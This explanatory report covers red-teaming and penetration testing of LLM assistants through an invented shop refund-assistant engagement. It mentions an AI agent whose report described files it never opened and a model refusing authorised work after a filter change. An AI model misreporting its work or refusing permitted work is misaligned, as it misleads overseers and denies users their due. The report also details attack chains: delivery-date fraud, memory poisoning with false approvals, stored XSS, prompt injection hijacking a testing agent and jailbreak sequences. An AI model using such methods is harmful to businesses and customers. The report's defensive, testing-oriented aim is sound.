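On 9 November 2026, Promptfoo had about 27,000 stars on GitHub, garak 10,000, AI-Infra-Guard 7,400 and PyRIT 4,800, according to Agent Security Index. These counts don't rank the tools by use, because a star shows only that a GitHub user found the project interesting at some point, not that they ran it. The tools also have different audiences. Promptfoo is meant for any developer who builds on a language model, while PyRIT is meant for a much smaller group of security specialists.

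Download counts can overstate or understate how widely a tool is used. HelpMeTest's example installs garak from scratch on every run, so a team that makes 20 code changes each working day would add more than 400 downloads a month. A large company that keeps its own copy might add only one download for hundreds of developers.

The Singapore pilot is stronger evidence because it names companies and describes what they tested. But those companies volunteered for a government programme, and most applications don't get that kind of attention. Vendors' customer lists are weaker evidence, since a customer may have bought a product for one project or never used it to stop a release.

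0x4d31 writes that organisations with mature AI red teaming report 60% fewer AI-related security incidents, but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, these organisations probably also have more security staff and better access controls, which could account for much of the difference.

None of these figures measures the share of teams that test before release. A useful survey would take a random sample of teams with a finished application and ask whether they scanned the latest version before releasing it to customers, and whether a scan result had ever delayed a release. If a team has run hundreds of scans and never delayed a release, its product may be excellent, or the team may be ignoring the results.

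### How a release gate goes wrong

When a shop's assistant keeps failing a test that uses a story about a broken kettle to get a refund, a developer may add a line about broken kettles to the system prompt. The assistant then passes the test but still gives a refund for the same story about a toaster. The shop can detect this by hiding some of its test attacks from the developers who make the fixes. If the success rate falls from 6% to 1% on the visible attacks but stays at 6% on the hidden ones, the fixes work only against attacks the developers have seen. The shop needs to replace the hidden attacks from time to time, because developers learn what they are from the failures.

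A team can also pass a baseline check with an assistant that refuses too much. Suppose a shop adds a filter that stops nearly every attack but also blocks 2% of honest customers. If one chat in 1,000 is an attack, then in 10,000 chats the filter stops about 10 attacks and blocks about 200 honest customers. The attack success rate (ASR) looks excellent because it doesn't count the blocked customers.

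Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They score the user's request separately from the model's response, so a reviewer can tell a sensible refusal from an unhelpful one. IMDA likewise includes tests for overcautious replies and recommends measuring how well the application does its normal job when nobody is attacking it. The shop should also set a minimum for this, such as 98 of 100 valid refund requests succeeding. These requests should include angry messages, clumsy English and real exception codes from managers, since these look most like attacks.

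After a few weeks of false alarms, someone will set the system to rerun failed tests until they pass. With up to three tries, a real fault that shows up in half of all runs will get through 87.5% of the time. The team should let a failed result stand until someone has explained it. If most failures turn out to be the evaluator's mistakes, the team should fix the evaluator.

The most serious mistake is to treat a good scan result as a substitute for a design change. Suppose the refund tool still runs under a shop-wide account, and the team plans to move it to the customer's own login. If the full scan finds no unauthorised refunds a week before launch, the move can start to look unnecessary. But a single attack that the scan missed could still reach every order in the database, so the shop should make the narrower login a condition of release, whatever the scan finds.

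## What professional penetration testing adds

Suppose the refund assistant has passed its release gate. The refund function runs under the customer's own login and looks up managers' approvals in the database. None of the 300 attacks produced a refund that broke the rules. The shop then hires two penetration testers for two weeks.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides this kind of work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when the manual was still a draft. The engagement below is invented but follows those phases.

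### Planning: scope and permission

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so the testers need written authorisation that names what they may attack. The shop can't authorise everything itself because it rents its servers and uses another company's model. Noumi and colleagues warn that scanning infrastructure a customer doesn't wholly own can count as unauthorised access even if the customer ordered the test. The shop therefore has to get permission from the server host and the model provider, or exclude their systems from the test.

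| Point | What the shop and the testers agree |
| --- | --- |
| In scope | The test copy of the assistant, its tools, the chat page, the seller's form and the page where staff read chats |
| Out of scope | The payment provider, the model company's servers and real customers |
| Accounts | Two customers, one seller and one support employee, all invented |
| Goals | Get money that the rules don't allow, read another customer's data, gain an employee's rights |
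| Limits | No flooding of the service outside an agreed hour; stop and phone the shop if real data appears |
| Results | A written report, a meeting with the developers and one retest |

The limit on flooding has a practical reason. In one case from Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), testers found that a large volume of demanding requests could make a financial company's fraud detection application unusable for its real users. (Cobalt sells penetration tests.)

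### Reconnaissance and mapping

The testers first learn what they can from outside. They might use the way the assistant refuses requests to guess its model family, then look up that family's known weaknesses.

Next they map every point where someone can reach or influence the assistant, the data that passes through it and the safeguards that protect it. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes a similar, mainly manual process. The firm's testers identify the inputs the model relies on, then examine its connections to other software and the business rules behind them.

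For the shop, the most useful part of this phase may be an hour with the support staff. The testers learn three things that nobody had put on the list of risks:

- If a customer reports that a parcel arrived late, the assistant can correct the delivery date.
- Customers may keep a damaged item that cost less than $50, because return postage isn't worth paying.
- Support staff read customers' chats on an internal web page.

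### Exploitation: small faults that add up to a loss

One tester logs in as a customer who has made 40 purchases over the past two years, at an average price of $30. He then does the following:

1. He picks an order from last year and complains that the parcel arrived only yesterday. The assistant apologises and corrects the delivery date.
2. He reports that the item was broken and asks for a refund.
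3. The refund function counts 30 days from the delivery date, finds that the request is in time and pays.
4. The item cost less than $50, so the assistant tells him to keep it.
5. He repeats this with the other 39 orders.

The customer keeps all the goods and gets back $1,200 (40 × $30). Each part of the design looked reasonable by itself, because parcels do arrive late, a refund period has to start on some date, and paying the postage on a broken $30 kettle makes little sense.

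A scanner's attacking model might well have generated the story about the late parcel, but the scan would still have recorded no violation, because the shop's query for late refunds uses the delivery date that the customer has just changed. Sending 3,000 attacks instead of 300 wouldn't have helped. Someone had to notice that the rule depended on information the customer controlled.

Noumi and colleagues treat this kind of chaining as a separate job from reading the code, probing the running application and attacking the model. A system that does only the other three jobs will report the small faults individually and miss any vulnerability that exists only when they are linked.

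The second tester finds a stored cross-site scripting fault, a type that web testers looked for long before chatbots and that barely involves the language model. She sends the assistant a message containing a script. The customer's chat page displays it as harmless text, but the staff page runs it with the permissions of whichever employee opens the chat. If that employee is a manager, the script can create an exception code for a late refund. garak's probes for this kind of attack checked the assistant's replies but did not open the staff page.

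Conventional web scanners can have a similar blind spot. Noumi and colleagues describe scans that finish normally but miss every page behind the login, because a small error in the login settings left the scanner logged out.

### Persistence and impact

In the *persistence* phase, the testers check whether an attack can outlast the conversation or gain further rights. The refund assistant saves a short note about each customer for later chats. A tester gets it to save a note saying that a manager has approved all his returns. The next day, in a new chat, the assistant reads the note and requests a late refund. The refund function finds no approval in the database and rejects the request. The testers report the fault anyway, because support staff read the same notes and might believe them.

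The impact phase estimates the harm that could follow from these results. The shop can count the customers with old orders under $50 and calculate the most it could lose through changed delivery dates. The loss from the fault on the staff page is harder to estimate because the fault could expose every chat that the employee can open.

The findings need different kinds of knowledge:

| Fault | What a tester needs to know |
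| --- | --- |
| A new delivery date restarts the refund period | How the shop handles late parcels and damaged goods |
| The staff page runs a customer's code | Ordinary web security, and that the staff page exists |
| A saved note carries a false approval into the next chat | How the assistant's memory works and who else reads it |
| A customer can extract the system prompt | Very little, since a scanner has attacks for this |

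### The report and the retest

A useful report gives the steps for repeating each attack, the number of attempts and successes, the possible loss and the cause. According to NeuralTrust, the draft manual also asked for measures such as the attack success rate and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. These measures are useful for the model's behaviour, which varies, but not for the fault on the staff page, which can be exploited every time.

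TrustedSec separates individual findings from their root causes. In the shop's case, the root cause is that the refund rule relies on a delivery date that a customer can change. Telling the assistant in its system prompt never to change the delivery date of an old order would probably make the attack fail more often, but it wouldn't fix that cause. It would be better for the refund function to use the delivery company's record and for a person to handle disputes. The shop's query for late refunds should use that record too.

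The report should also list what the testers didn't cover. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends this, along with a retest after the fixes. If the testers had no time to examine image uploads in the seller's form, the lack of findings there isn't evidence that the uploads are secure.

In the retest, the testers repeat the original attacks and try to get around the repairs. The draft manual also included a way to detect each confirmed attack in live use. The shop could set an alert for any refund that soon follows a large change in the delivery date, which would have caught this fraud even if nobody had found the fault before launch.

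### What Cobalt's tests found

Cobalt publishes some of the few figures on the results of professional penetration tests of LLM applications. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, which announces its 2026 report, rates 32% of the findings in AI and LLM applications as high risk, compared with 12% in Cobalt's overall data. Clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk LLM findings, the lowest share for any type of application. About 20 of every 100 findings in LLM applications were therefore high risk and still open.

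The 2025 report put the share of fixed findings at 21%. It pools LLM tests from 2022 to early 2025, and Cobalt describes the 2026 edition as built on five years of data, so the two figures don't describe separate years. Clients may have become better at fixing these faults, but some of the increase could come from clients who have since fixed old ones.

The data covers more than 2,700 organisations, and an outside research firm, the Cyentia Institute, analysed it. However, Cobalt sells these tests, and its clients aren't a random sample. Companies that pay for a penetration test may take security more seriously than others or have riskier products. The 32% is also a share of findings, not of applications. It would rise if testers found fewer minor faults in LLM applications, even if the number of serious ones stayed the same.

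Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low repair rate largely to weaknesses inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves. That is probably part of the explanation. The serious LLM faults that clients did fix took only 19 days on average in the 2025 report, less than for any other type of test, which suggests that they fixed the easy ones. But a client who can't change the model can often change the code around it, as the shop did with its refund function. Many findings also have little to do with the model, as the 2025 report's list of the most common ones shows:

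| Finding in LLM tests, 2024 | Share of all findings |
| --- | --- |
| SQL injection | **19.4%** |
| Insecure handling of the model's output | 14.5% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | **9.7%** |
| Denial of service through the model | 5.5% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4.2% |
| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% |

The two findings in bold are ordinary web vulnerabilities, and together they make up 29% of the total, two and a half times the share of prompt injection. This suggests that a company that buys a test of the model alone would miss a large part of what testers usually find. The table covers findings of every severity, so it doesn't show which ones clients left unfixed.

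Cobalt also argues that automated tools can't replace people. In its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 78% of security teams had seen automated tools miss faults, and the share who preferred full automation had fallen by 20 percentage points in a year. However, a team needed to have seen only one miss to be counted in the 78%, and human testers miss faults too.

Cobalt's case studies have a similar gap. In one, a tester asked a financial analysis tool for restricted data, and the tool refused. The tester then led it step by step beyond its permitted role. Cobalt presents this as a job for human creativity, but PyRIT and Promptfoo can also run such gradual conversations, and Cobalt doesn't report whether anyone tried either tool. A better comparison would run a scanner and human testers on the same application, then count what each found and the other missed.

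### What the scan and the testers give each other

The shop should run its baseline assessment before the testers arrive. Otherwise it pays specialists to find faults that a free tool could have found overnight, such as the assistant revealing its system prompt. Once the developers have fixed or accepted the known faults, the testers can spend their time on the staff page and the refund rules.

The baseline also saves the testers preparation. The shop can hand over:

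- the system prompt, the tool permissions and a diagram of how the parts connect
- the logs of past scans, with the attack prompts and the tool calls they caused
- the evaluator's known error rates and the replies that staff labelled by hand
- the list of accepted risks
- working test accounts and a clean snapshot of the test copy

Expired logins and missing permissions are problems that TrustedSec's Walton knows well. If they take a day and a half from each of two testers during a two-week test, the client loses 3 of the 20 working days it paid for, or 15%.

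Sharing the scan results may lead the testers to look mainly in the areas the scan covered. To reduce this risk, one of the two testers could spend the first day without the results. Real attackers won't have the shop's logs either, though they can spend months on an attack and the testers have only two weeks.

After the engagement, the shop adds the findings to its automated tests. For the delivery date attack, the regression test would change the date on an old order, ask for a refund and compare the result with the delivery company's record. The shop can then repeat that check on every version with little effort, while the testers may not return for a year. NeuralTrust describes the same process in the draft manual.

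### When people should go first, and when tools are enough

There is a good case for involving a specialist much earlier. The fault in the refund period existed as soon as someone decided that the assistant could correct delivery dates. Fixing it then would have meant changing a sentence in a design document, whereas fixing it two weeks before launch means adding a connection to the delivery company, changing the refund function and running another full scan.

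A one-day design review could have caught the problem. For each tool, the reviewer asks which account it runs under, which information it trusts, and who can change that information. The last question would have led the reviewer to the delivery date. Microsoft's AI red team reportedly also recommends starting by hand.

An early design review can't replace the later penetration test, because there is nothing running to attack yet and the design will change. It wouldn't have found the fault on the staff page, which was a coding mistake in a sound design. For an application that moves money, it makes sense to review the design first, scan once the assistant works, and run the full penetration test shortly before launch, with enough time left for repairs.

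Other teams can reasonably use tools alone. An assistant that answers questions from public help pages, and that can't call tools or access customer data, can embarrass its owner or give wrong answers, but a penetration tester would have little to steal. A scan, a few hours of manual testing and an ordinary check of the website should be enough.

A small shop can also limit how much money it could lose in an attack. If its code caps automatic refunds at $20 each and $200 a day, and someone checks the total every morning, an attacker could take a few hundred dollars before anyone noticed, which is probably less than a penetration test would cost. The shop can't cap a leak of customer data in the same way, because a single night may be enough to expose every address in the database. A small team therefore has a stronger reason to pay for outside help if its assistant can read other people's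 records than if it can only issue small refunds.

In Cobalt's early 2025 survey of 450 security professionals, one-third said their organisation didn't regularly assess the security of its generative AI products.

### How far AI agents can replace the testers

The difference between a scanner that repeats known attacks and a person who thinks of new ones is becoming less clear, because AI agents can now plan attacks, write the code for them and try a different approach when an attack fails.

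*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) claims that an agent can reduce red teaming "from weeks to hours". All three authors work for Dreadnode, which sells the platform. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes and runs a script, scores the replies and prepares a report.

In the paper's example, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model, with 68 harmful goals. It completed 674 attacks in about three hours and saved labour because the operator wrote no code. But the target was a bare model with no documents, customers or refund tool, so the test covered only a small part of the engagement described above. Nobody timed a human team on the same task, and the authors acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choices with an expert's. They expect a comprehensive assessment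 to take days.

The reported success rate of 85% also needs a closer look. The results table lists these outcomes:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial success | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

Jailbreaks and partial successes add up to 421 of the 674 attacks, or 62.5%. The paper also counts 573 "findings", or 85% of the attacks, of which 421 have a severity of medium or higher and 152 are low. The matching totals of 421 suggest that the 85% includes 152 replies that the same table counts as refusals.

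Better evidence for automation comes from an earlier study, cited by Dheekonda and colleagues, of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 LLM challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, which could account for some of the gap. Attackers in a set challenge are also told what counts as winning, whereas the shop's testers had to work out that a changed delivery date was worth money. In the GreyZone tests described earlier, which used whole applications, Dreadnode's service succeeded in only about a quarter of its runs.

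Noumi and colleagues are more cautious after building an automated platform of their own. They describe several ways in which such a system can fail without anyone noticing:

- In one scan, the agent's final report contradicted its own evidence and described files it had never opened. By then the early evidence no longer fitted into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.
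- Two customers repeated a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings.
- The model that wrote the attacks began to refuse authorised work it had done a week earlier, because its provider had tightened a safety filter.

If a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, instructions take up 12,000 of them, and each phase adds 28,000 tokens of new material, the window fills after (200,000 − 12,000) / 28,000 ≈ 6.7 phases. An agent working through OWASP's eight phases in one session would therefore lose some of its early notes before it wrote the report. If separate agents handle the phases and pass on summaries of 1,500 tokens, the same window can hold about 125 summaries. A larger window would also delay this loss. These figures are calculations rather than measurements, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the platform.

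Its most important advice for the shop is that ordinary code must check the address of every request the testing agent makes and block anything outside the agreed scope. The agent reads text that an attacker may have written, including the doctored manual, so a prompt injection can hijack the tester as well as the target. An instruction to attack only the test copy is therefore no more reliable than the instruction to refund only within 30 days.

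The strongest recent evidence of what agents can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first time any model had completed an attack on a much smaller, weakly defended network.

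Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated $50 in computing costs. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, so the result is a poor guide to an attack on a defended company. These conditions matter less for an authorised test, where the shop can switch off its defences and give the tester an account.

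Technical skill may therefore not keep human testers ahead. An agent of this quality could probably find the fault on the staff page, and perhaps the one in the refund period too if it had the code and the shop's written rules. It would have more trouble with unwritten rules, such as the one letting customers keep cheap damaged goods, which someone had to learn by asking the support staff. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares human-guided and autonomous AI attacks on live targets, and finds that both reduced the need for expertise without removing it. The autonomous agents were also often noisy and repetitive.

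For now, the shop's best choice is probably a specialist who uses such agents. Testing firms are starting to adopt them. TrustedSec, for example, announced in October 2026 that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network. A person still has to agree the scope, confirm the findings and explain them to whoever decides on the release. The shop should ask which parts of the work a person will do, since a high price doesn't guarantee that anyone will talk to its support staff.

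Attackers will have similar agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the institute's results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Even a recent penetration test may therefore give the shop less reassurance if it predates these models.

### Whether a law or standard requires an independent test

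The answer depends on what the application does and where. Three texts are particularly relevant to a shop like this one:

- The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires adversarial testing from companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. This duty falls on the maker of the model, not on a shop that builds a refund assistant with it.
- Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for regular testing of the measures that protect personal data, where appropriate. It doesn't prescribe a penetration test or an outside tester.
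- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, goes further for systems that handle card data. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, has separate requirements for vulnerability scans every three months and for a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. The tester may be an employee but must be qualified and independent of the team responsible for the system.

None of the three requires an outside test of every LLM application. Under PCI DSS, a scan can't replace the penetration test, though a shop that leaves all card handling to its payment provider usually has fewer duties. Under the GDPR, a recorded baseline and regular repeat tests could help the shop show that it tests its safeguards, but a regulator would decide whether that was enough for the data at risk. Other countries and industries have their own rules, and a large customer or an insurer may require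 a test by contract.

Standards specific to AI security are still developing. OWASP's *AI Exchange* lists ISO/IEC 27090 as the global standard for AI security and describes the security standard for the EU AI Act as a draft. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 risks to controls in 25 frameworks, including the AI Act. A link shows that a risk and a control concern the same subject, but not that the framework requires a test or that a scanner's report would satisfy an auditor.

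Government guidance tends to leave the choice open. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists selecting and contracting a third party as a planning task for red teaming, and its guide covers both automated tools and manual work. If the shop needs a test for an audit, it should ask the auditor beforehand who may do it, what it must cover and how recent it must be. The auditor may not accept a report that covers only the model or predates the last change to the refund tool.
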